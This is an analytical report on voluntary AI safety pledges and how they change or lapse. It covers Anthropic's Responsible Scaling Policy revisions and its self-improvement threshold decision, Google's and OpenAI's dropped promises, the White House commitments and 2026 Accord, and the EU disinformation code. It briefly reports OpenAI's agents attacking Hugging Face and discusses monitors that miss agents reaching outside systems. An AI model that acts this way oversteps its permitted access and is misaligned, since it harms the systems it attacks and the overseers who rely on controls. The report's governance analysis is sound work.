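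No scenario covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the situation Anthropic calls likely and the one where the old pause commitment would have mattered most. The standards of evidence also make delay less likely, because neither duty to delay applies if Anthropic can't tell how close its rivals are or how good their safeguards are.

A leading developer's duty to delay also weakens as it delays, because its lead shrinks. If Anthropic were six months ahead and needed a year to build the safeguards, it would have to delay at first. But after several months its lead might no longer look significant, and it could resume without the safeguards.

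### Does the collective-action argument hold?

Anthropic gave three reasons for concluding that its old policy had a structural problem. One was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that their risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial gave unclear results. The ambiguity made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act, though Anthropic itself adopted the safeguards in doubtful cases. The ambiguity is therefore a good reason to expect thresholds to persuade others less, but a weak reason to drop the duty to meet them.

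Anthropic also cited a political climate that favored competitiveness over safety, and safeguards that one company may be unable to build. For example, the research organization RAND has defined a security level, SL5, that would stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable state hackers, and judged it "currently not possible." But a pause commitment exists for cases where a company cannot provide the safeguards, so this last reason can be read as a forecast that the old policy would one day have made Anthropic stop. Anthropic could have avoided this by defining the policy's higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily. To its credit, it considered doing so and decided that it would undermine the spirit of the policy.

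A pause by one careful developer makes the world safer if its next model would add more danger than its absence would. Its absence adds danger because the field goes ahead with less safety research and one fewer careful competitor. Anthropic argues that pausing adds more danger when rivals are careless, but its policy has no estimate of either danger. The answer probably depends on the type of risk. If several companies already sell models that help with a known weapon, another adds little risk. If Anthropic would be first to build a system that can dramatically speed up AI research, that model could be very dangerous, and a pause might delay everyone.

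A pause could also change what rivals do, which this comparison leaves out. Anthropic's strategy assumes that other companies will follow its example, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the "Race to the Top." In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. If so, rivals might also copy a costly pause. Amodei responds that a leading company has more influence than one that has fallen behind, though he concedes in a footnote that a company that is behind still has some.

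The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the strategy is worthwhile. He argues that Anthropic's race to build powerful AI pushes its rivals to race too, which would make *b* smaller than Anthropic thinks. He also argues that the safety standard Anthropic pulls them toward is "woefully inadequate."

Commercial interest makes the argument harder to judge from outside. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes the business and its risks for investors. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core plan in the filing is to use AI to improve AI, and it claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company with that plan has a reason to give up an unconditional pause whether or not the safety argument is sound. This doesn't refute the argument,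 but it is a reason to want estimates from someone else.

Anthropic says the old policy led it to develop filters that block dangerous questions and answers, because it needed them to comply with ASL-3. It hopes the Roadmap will push its teams in the same way. But the filters were a condition of releasing a model, and Roadmap goals aren't. A team that misses a goal can expect an embarrassing entry in the next Risk Report rather than a possible launch delay. Anthropic replies that it has championed publicly declared goals for legislation, and that a demanding, openly graded goal is more realistic than a requirement no company can meet alone.

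### Five versions between February and July

Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times in less than five months.

| Version and date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | A new definition of the threshold for automated AI research; changes to internal feedback on Risk Reports; a statement that Anthropic may pause outside the scenarios in Appendix A |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review, approves the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings |
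| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | A new definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; new rules for reports on individual models |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Another definition of the threshold for automated AI research; narrower internal access to unredacted Risk Reports; disclosure of each redaction; permission to divide a review among several reviewers |

Some of these changes strengthened the policy. Under version 3.0, Anthropic consulted the trust when choosing its reviewers, and since version 3.2 it has needed the trust's approval for its choice. The strength of this check depends on who controls the company. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), the trust would elect a majority of the board after the IPO, while the seven founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Mowshowitz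 adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Version 3.3 made the weapons threshold easier to meet in one way and harder in another. Under version 3.0, a model had to help expert-backed teams cause damage "far beyond" that of disasters such as COVID-19. Damage comparable to COVID-19 is now enough, but the model has to stand in for scarce experts, of whom there may be only hundreds in the world.

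Other changes reduced scrutiny inside the company. Version 3.0 called for separate internal reviewers of each Risk Report, but by version 3.4 Anthropic promised only to seek comprehensive internal feedback. It also stopped giving unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees now see the full text, and the rest see a minimally redacted version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes this change to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material. The explanation is plausible, but fewer people can now notice if the public version omits something important.

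Anthropic changed the threshold for automated AI research more often than any other. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this with two tests, either of which is enough. The first requires that the company's models be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, with automation plausibly causing much of the doubling.

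Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more computing power each bring a threefold improvement in a normal year, or ninefold together, so doubling the rate would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a year. Researchers who become twice as productive don't necessarily double the rate of progress, because their work is only one input.

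Version 3.4 kept the test of replacing staff and made the test of doubling harder to meet. Progress must now be both double the rate expected without AI and double the fastest rate Anthropic saw, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed significantly. Further acceleration must seem likely, whereas before it only had to be possible.

Suppose the fastest past rate of progress was ninefold a year, and that without AI tools, progress would have slowed to threefold a year. If AI tools bring it back up to ninefold, Anthropic has made two years of expected progress in one. That could cross the threshold in version 3.1. It wouldn't cross the one in version 3.4, because doubling the fastest past rate would take 81-fold progress in a year.

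Anthropic's reason was that the threshold should catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace, whereas a steady overall rate of progress may continue as it is. But a company whose progress depends heavily on research done by AI has the same problem overseeing that research whether its overall pace rises or stays level. The revision therefore removed a case that an overseer might still have wanted to know about.

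### The threshold decision of November 2026

Anthropic's first decision that it had met this threshold came in a filing for investors, where false statements can bring legal liability. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant paragraph. In the original of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In the first amendment, on 2 November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and admitted that it had already failed to notice an acceleration in time. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress."

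The last version also dropped the statement about current models. A day earlier, however, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card, its report on the model's abilities and safety. In the card, as quoted by Zinner, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain," and found that it was not close to replacing the company's researchers. The two statements are compatible because the card concerns one model, while the filing concerns the pace Anthropic expects from its future work.

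Outside evidence suggests the decision was at least close. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the relevant part of Anthropic's August Risk Report with access to the unredacted text. In the public version, the acceleration was "less than a factor of 2." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it hadn't.

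In a broader assessment on 5 November, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Because the range includes values above and below two, the estimate can't settle whether Anthropic had passed a twofold threshold.

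Forecasts let a company act sooner than benchmark results do, because those results arrive after the research that produced them. A company that waits for proof of acceleration will act late, as Anthropic admits it has in the past. But outsiders can't check the forecasts. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't name the future models, the acceleration Anthropic expects from them or the date. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't discuss because of Anthropic's redactions.

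### What the decision triggered

The table goes through the clauses of version 3.4 that might apply.

| Clause | What sets it off | After 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Regular Risk Report | The passage of three to six months | The next report is due by about February 2027, and Anthropic must discuss the threshold and whether it meets the industry recommendation |
| Report within 30 days | Anthropic decides that a model it already uses internally poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analyzed | A forecast about future models doesn't start the 30 days |
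| Compulsory external review | A heavily redacted Risk Report covers a highly capable model | Not yet due, if no current model is highly capable |
| External review on request | The Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one | Available with or without the decision |
| Delay as the leader | A highly capable model exists or is imminent, and rivals are clearly well behind | The forecast may meet the condition about the model, but rivals are close |
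| Delay to match careful rivals | Strong evidence that every relevant rival has contained the risk | No duty without that evidence |
| Approval by the board and trust | An argument from marginal risk plays a major role in going ahead | Due only if Anthropic relies on that argument |
| Company plan for automated research | No separate trigger; it summarizes goals and duties set out elsewhere | The work continues, with no new deadline |

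None of these clauses required Anthropic to stop training. Amodei's own description of the race shows why the leader scenario was unlikely to apply. In his November essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In such a race, a company would find it hard to have clear evidence that no rival will soon build a comparable model.

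The entry on external review is based on a mismatch in the policy. Anthropic can meet the threshold through the company's overall pace of progress, but the review clause and Appendix A depend on whether a particular model crosses it. If the pace doubles because many models have each helped a little, there may be no single model that counts as highly capable. A stricter reading would treat every model behind the acceleration as highly capable, and the Responsible Scaling Officer has the power to decide between the readings. A company that wanted the threshold to trigger a review could simply write that meeting it by either route is enough.

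Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and the implications, and promised further reports. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes the amendment of 2 November, in which Anthropic said it didn't currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and create new leading models without meaningful human oversight. It was already considering an update to the Responsible Scaling Policy to preserve human control over that work. Such an update could be stricter than version 3.4, which has no such limit.

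### The delay, the 14-day wait and the evaluators

Amodei had called for a slower pace before the filings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access. He also proposed that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others. Mowshowitz read the October filing to mean that Anthropic would take the remaining steps only if the whole industry did.

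The second essay, on 30 November, went further. Amodei outlined a law with five elements, which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists as risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He also described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily:

- It had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purposes were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.
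- After it trains any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable.
- It had begun to work with embedded evaluators.

The delay resembles what the old pause commitment would have produced, since Anthropic held back a training run until its safeguards improved. But Appendix A did not require it, and Anthropic can end the delay when it is satisfied. The delay was also not a response to the decision of 10 November, since the October filing, according to Tech Trenches, had already disclosed that Anthropic had "recently" decided to postpone pretraining by more than a month. Amodei wrote that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay.

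Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay. Outsiders never saw the original date in November and won't see when pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when the model's security and alignment are good enough. It adds that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Mythos 5.2 ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Delaying a model that customers have never heard of costs less, at least at first, than holding back one that is ready to sell.

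The October filing is some evidence against the strongest form of this objection. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Outsiders can't establish how far the date moved or whether the security work needed the time. Amodei argues that six weeks is a substantial loss in a race this close. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley points to another loss Amodei describes, moving many researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety.

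The 14-day wait is harder to check because it restricts how people use a model inside the company. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and a better method for making a model follow instructions could count as either alignment or capability work. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases. Tech Trenches replies that Amodei assigns no one to check the 14 days and doesn't promise a public log of which projects used the model. The wait is also shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. He describes it as an experiment and a small first step.

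Embedded evaluators are well placed to check both measures, since they could see the training schedule and the records of who used a model. METR had already worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Yet Mowshowitz thinks the commitment has "not entirely survived contact with reality," because the laboratories want to protect their intellectual property and have given evaluators less access than they promised. Evaluators also need permission to publish what they find. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for future models, which partly informed the November decision, but could not share them.

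## What happens to a pledge when a signatory or sponsor changes course?

When Anthropic ended its pause commitment in February 2026, it announced the change and argued for it. Few pledges end so openly. A company can also delete a promise from a web page, stop acting on it, replace it with a new text, or keep the wording but change what it refers to. A government that sponsored a pledge can lose interest in it or be replaced.

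| How the pledge ends | What outsiders can see | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Formal notice | A dated announcement that the promise no longer holds | Anthropic's pause commitment, February 2026 |
| Deletion from a web page | A gap, if they have a copy of the old page | Google's list of AI applications it would not pursue, February 2025 |
| Lapse | Very little, because people simply stop acting on the promise | The White House commitments of July 2023, after the change of president |
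| Replacement by a new text | Two texts to compare | OpenAI's ban on military use, January 2024 |
| Reinterpretation | A familiar phrase or figure that now refers to something else | OpenAI's promise of computing power for alignment research, 2023 to 2024 |

A single pledge can end in more than one of these ways. Google, for example, published new principles on the day it deleted its old list. Formal notice gives a date after which people know to stop relying on the promise. If a pledge lapses without notice, the company can go on getting credit for it after abandoning it.

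### Promises that Google and OpenAI dropped on their own

In June 2018, Google published *AI at Google: our principles*, after thousands of its employees protested Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out technologies for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

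On 4 February 2025, Google replaced these principles with a version that had no such list. Two executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained the revision in a blog post, writing that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that, among other things, "supports national security". In place of the exclusions, Google promised human oversight and due diligence, in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

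Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out building a system that selects targets for a lawful air strike, because its main purpose would be to help injure people. Under the 2025 principles, Google could build one with suitable oversight. Google had said in 2018 that it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned, so revising the principles broke no rule, though few readers would have expected that remark to cover the ban on weapons.

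The argument about competition is a reason for someone in a democracy to do military work. It is a poor reason to delete the exclusion on surveillance that violates international norms, because such surveillance fits badly with the values Google invoked. Google could answer that its reference to human rights still rules such work out. If so, it gained little by deleting a clear sentence that outsiders could hold it to.

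OpenAI had changed its usage policies, the rules for customers, a year earlier. The old policies prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. On 10 January 2024 the company issued a shorter policy that told users not to harm themselves or others. The new policy still banned developing or using weapons but no longer had a general ban on military use. Sam Biddle reported the deletion in The Intercept two days later.

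An OpenAI spokesperson told Biddle that the company wanted principles that were "easy to remember and apply". OpenAI later added that some national security work fitted its mission. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and said the old wording had left it unclear whether such projects were allowed.

That was a fair complaint, since DARPA is part of the military but much of the software is civilian. An exception for defensive cybersecurity would have resolved it. OpenAI instead permitted a much wider range of work, such as helping an army plan its logistics. The old ban on "military and warfare" uses had plainly covered such work, so the revision was more than a clarification. In June 2025 the US Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

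OpenAI's promise of computing power is harder to follow because the company never formally withdrew it. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team that would work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote as he left that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team that month and said it would integrate the work across its research.

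In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was committed, as it had said in July 2023, to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". This changed both the purpose of the pledge and the total to which the 20% applied. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 500 a few years later, the original promise would amount to 20 units, or 4% of the later total, and Altman's version would amount to 100.

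Altman's version therefore looks more generous, but it covers far more activities. Testing a product before release or filtering harmful requests could count as a safety effort, and OpenAI would have to pay for much of that anyway. The 2023 promise was for research on a problem that might not affect any product for years. OpenAI has apparently never published the figures that would show whether it kept either promise.

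### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, President Joe Biden's administration announced a pledge by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in a White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The administration also promised to follow the pledge with an executive order, a directive that a president can issue without Congress, and to seek bipartisan legislation.

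The companies made eight commitments, ranging from testing models before release to research on bias. Promises about particular models applied only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the companies gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but they named nobody to decide when that condition was met.

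Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government but relied heavily on voluntary commitments, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. Congress did not pass a matching law, and Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

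The revocation ended the duty to report test results. It had no direct effect on the companies' pledge, which predated the order and was voluntary, but in January 2025 the pledge did lose a sponsor that might ask companies about it. Under the pledge's own terms, the revocation was if anything a reason to keep the pledge going, because the closest federal rule had disappeared. A company could argue that the EU's AI Act has since met the condition for ending the pledge, because the Act covers testing, security and labels on AI-generated content. But the companies made the pledge to the US government, and the Act doesn't apply to models they offer only to Americans.

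Anthropic deleted the commitments from its website a few weeks later without giving notice. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that they were missing from the company's transparency hub, which describes its safety practices, and Kyle Wiggers reported this in TechCrunch in March 2025. The deleted material included promises to share information about AI risks with industry and governments, and to research bias and discrimination. After the report, Anthropic said that it still stood by the 2023 commitments, that the hub still reflected its progress on them, and that it would add a section showing where its work aligned with them.

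If Anthropic's statement is accurate, the company had removed a description of the pledge but kept the pledge itself. Outsiders had no way to know that until someone asked. The reply also offered an account of progress, which is slightly different from the list of promises the company had deleted. Readers can use a list to notice a promise the company has done nothing about, but an account of progress leaves that promise out.

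### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 Accord

Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June 2026, Trump then signed an order asking companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and companies had pushed for 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Participation is voluntary. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order states it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

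The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump had just told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as the term for AI. The signatories were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies were in the first group to make the voluntary commitments in July 2023. Of the six companies whose leaders signed, only xAI had not made the 2023 commitments.

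The table compares the two texts. The Accord's wording comes from The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes most of it.

| Subject | July 2023 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring | Internal and outside testers attack models before release, looking at misuse, societal risks and national security | Internal controls monitor abilities and alignment during training and deployment, for cyber, biological and chemical threats among others | Adds alignment and monitoring during training; drops societal risks |
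| Models that hack | None specifically | Controls keep models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways | Added |
| Internal oversight | None | A team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Added |
| Outside checks | Outside testers, and incentives for outsiders to report flaws | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls | Adds auditing; drops incentives for reporting flaws |
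| Board | None | An independent board committee receives reports and oversees repairs | Added |
| Sharing information | With other companies and governments, on risks and attempts to defeat safeguards | Companies meet to set standards and best practices | Drops sharing with governments |
| Model weights | Cybersecurity and protection against insiders | None specifically | Dropped |
| AI-generated content | Watermarks or other ways to identify audio and images | None | Dropped |
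| Public reports | On each model's abilities, limits and appropriate uses | None | Dropped |
| Research and public benefit | Research on bias, discrimination and privacy; AI for society's greatest challenges | None | Dropped |
| Relation to law | The pledge lasts until similar regulations come into force | Codifying the steps "may make sense"; companies commit whether or not the law requires it | The expiry condition is gone |

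The Accord has stronger provisions for checking a company's work. It gives an auditor the job of establishing whether the company's whole system of controls works. In 2023, an outside tester could find that a model gave dangerous answers, but no one had that broader job. The additions also cover a model's behavior during testing as well as after release, which makes them relevant to the summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

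But the public learns less. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses one in five attempts by its agents to reach outside systems. The auditor reports this to the board committee, which must see that the company fixes it, but the company doesn't have to publish the finding. The 2023 text at least committed companies to reporting publicly on what their models could do. Five of the six signatories can still be held to that promise in principle, since the four layers of the Accord don't replace or repeal the earlier pledge.

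Biden's administration presented the pledge as a step toward legislation, whereas Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the Accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes. "Morally binding" was Trump's phrase, and the White House announced no means of enforcement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices.

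Neither text has a procedure for revising it or requires a company to give notice before it leaves. The 2023 companies promised reports about their models, and the 2026 companies promised reports to their boards, but neither text requires anyone to tell the public whether a signatory is keeping the pledge.

Officials have since added to the Accord without rewriting it. The White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, it agreed deadlines with the companies for all four layers. Internal teams and partnerships with outside evaluators are due by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027 (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

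It is unclear how firm the dates are. LaCasse calls them binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the Accord itself nonbinding. HeadTopics' *White House Sets AI Safety Milestones for Tech Giants*, a summary of another outlet's report, says the companies are only aiming for their board committees to meet by the end of January.

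The dates still make the pledge easier to check. In January a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is. But officials and companies can move a deadline at their next meeting, and the Accord doesn't require them to record the change. The task force is also part of the executive branch, so a later president could close it, much as Trump ended Biden's order.

### The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026

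Freedom Bunker says that no company formally signed the Dumfries House Principles, but some reports disagree. LaCasse, citing the BBC, refers to Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, and Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) says that leading companies put their names to the text. However, Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the text has no list of signatories, and none of the other reports reproduces one, so LaCasse and Thesis9 may well have used these terms loosely.

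Most of the ten headings are broad. One is that AI is "an essential engine of human progress", and another is that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". Others are that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and that its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. According to a Politico report that Thesis9 cites, each heading has practical implications. One is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions in health, justice, education and security.

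The principle on human accountability is among the more specific. As Freedom Bunker describes it, humans must make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty, and a ceremonial sign-off isn't enough. A hospital would fail this test if its staff spent ten seconds approving each of an AI system's refusals of treatment. But the hospital took no part in the drafting, and the company that sold it the system doesn't make the decisions. The rule will therefore mostly apply to customers of the companies that helped write it.

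The principles also mention red lines on biological weapons, AI that copies itself autonomously, and attacks on critical systems. According to a Guardian report cited in Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026), these will require international agreement, and anyone who develops dangerous capabilities without safeguards should answer for it. This could mean that companies should respect the red lines now and governments should make them enforceable later, or that the red lines don't exist until governments agree on them. The second reading would suit a company that wanted to wait, and there is no body to reject it.

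The principles have no review date, and no one checks whether companies follow them. According to IT-Online, their stated aim is to frame human values and limits "against which we might judge our choices". *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Hassabis praised them for looking "beyond regulation" to questions about values. Thesis9 sees some indirect value in them, since campaigners and regulators can quote them at a company that acts differently. That is reasonable for a rule as specific as the one on human appeals, but a term as vague as "prudence" is hard to use this way.

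The Ditchley Foundation says only that it will keep supporting international efforts on AI. The most likely successor to the principles is a separate British government project. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a global AI agreement that leaders would ratify at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. If governments wrote the red lines into that agreement, they would replace the vaguest part of the principles with something firmer. Otherwise the principles will probably lapse, because nobody has a set date for deciding whether to keep them. Charles won't leave office after an election, as a president might, but the companies don't have to report to him.

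## What happens when a code of practice is tied to a law?

The EU has attached several of its codes of practice to laws, so companies that sign them often have to report on what they do, unlike the companies behind the Dumfries House Principles. Online platforms can leave the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, but they remain subject to the law behind it. That code has had three versions, and one prominent company has left it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a similar design and is only in its second year.

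### Three versions of the disinformation code

| Version | Signatories | Content | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | 16 | 21 commitments | Self-regulation |
| June 2022 | 34 at launch | 44 commitments, 127 measures | Voluntary, but written to become a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act |
| July 2025 | 42 in February 2025 | 43 commitments, 128 measures | Code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, with yearly independent audits |

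The figures for 2018 and 2022 come from a European Commission comparison, and those for 2025 come from Euronews (2025) and the code's own website, disinfocode.eu.

The early signatories included Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla, Microsoft and seven European trade associations (Wahl, 2020, *Self-Assessment Reports on EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*). Each company reported on its own progress, and the European Commission relied partly on those reports when it reviewed the code's first year in its *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation*.

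The Commission found that the code had increased public scrutiny of the platforms, but that the information they disclosed was "still insufficient", according to *Disinformation*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The gaps included a shared definition of misinformation and indicators of whether a policy worked, according to Digital Watch's *EU Commission assesses effectiveness of Code of Practice on Disinformation*. If one platform counts fake accounts and another counts misleading posts, their figures can't be compared. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, said it was time "to go beyond self-regulatory measures", EU Neighbours South reported.

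The 2022 version had numbered commitments, each divided into measures. Platforms also had to report indicators for their services, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers*. Signatories had six months to carry out what they had accepted and seven months to file a first report, as Brookings noted. A permanent task force would keep the text current. But the code still allowed partial subscription, in which a company signs only some of the chapters or measures, and the European Commission left signatories responsible for carrying out the commitments they chose.

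The Digital Services Act (DSA), the law behind the code, is a 2022 EU regulation on online services. Its heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess every year how their services contribute to risks such as election manipulation, act against those risks, and pay for an independent audit. Silicon UK's *EU’s ‘Revised’ Disinformation Code Of Practice Backed By Tech Giants* reported in 2022 that platforms breaking the code risked fines of up to 6% of global turnover. The fines are for breaking the DSA, so breaking the code could lead to them only indirectly.

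### Twitter leaves, and the law stays

Twitter signed the 2022 version of the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation four months before Elon Musk bought the company. In late May 2023 Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner for the internal market, announced that Twitter had left the code. The code had no penalty for leaving, but Breton warned that Twitter's obligations remained.

Those obligations came from the DSA. The Commission had designated Twitter, later renamed X, as a very large platform a month earlier, so from the end of August 2023 the company had to assess and reduce risks and submit to audits. But it no longer had to report every six months in the code's format, so outsiders lost a way to compare it with other platforms. *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) examines the first reports of five companies, including Twitter. *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*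 (2025), from EDMO, a European network of disinformation researchers, covers only four companies for the first half of 2024.

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023. One question was whether X's measures against manipulation worked, including Community Notes, the comments that users add to misleading posts. Two years later the Commission fined X €120 million for the misleading design of its paid blue checkmarks, the poor quality of its advertising archive, and its failure to give researchers access to public data.

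The fine concerned two subjects that the code also covers, advertising and access for researchers, but not X's handling of disinformation. The DSA has specific rules on both subjects. On disinformation, it requires X to reduce risks to an appropriate degree, and a failure to do that is much harder to prove. The law best replaced the abandoned promises where its rules were nearly as specific as the code's.

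### What the platforms dropped in 2025

In January 2025 the signatories asked the EU to convert the code into a code of conduct under the DSA, and the conversion took effect on 1 July. The text hardly changed, apart from technical amendments and small edits to the preamble, according to the disinfocode.eu version. But the large platforms submitted new, much shorter lists of the commitments they accepted. Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) counts how many fewer they accepted.

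| Chapter | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for fact-checkers | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Advertising | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Tools for users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Monitoring of the code | 145 | 111 | −23% |
| Integrity of services | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| Transparency Centre | 154 | 139 | −10% |
| Task force | 66 | 63 | −5% |
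| Total | 855 | 586 | −31% |

The totals are larger than the number of measures in the code, so the count evidently includes a measure once for each platform or service that accepted it. It also gives minor and major measures equal weight. Even so, the platforms dropped only 14% of their commitments in the three chapters on running the code (monitoring, the Transparency Centre and the task force), while they dropped 44% in the six chapters on what they do about disinformation, so they largely kept their promise to report but had less to report on.

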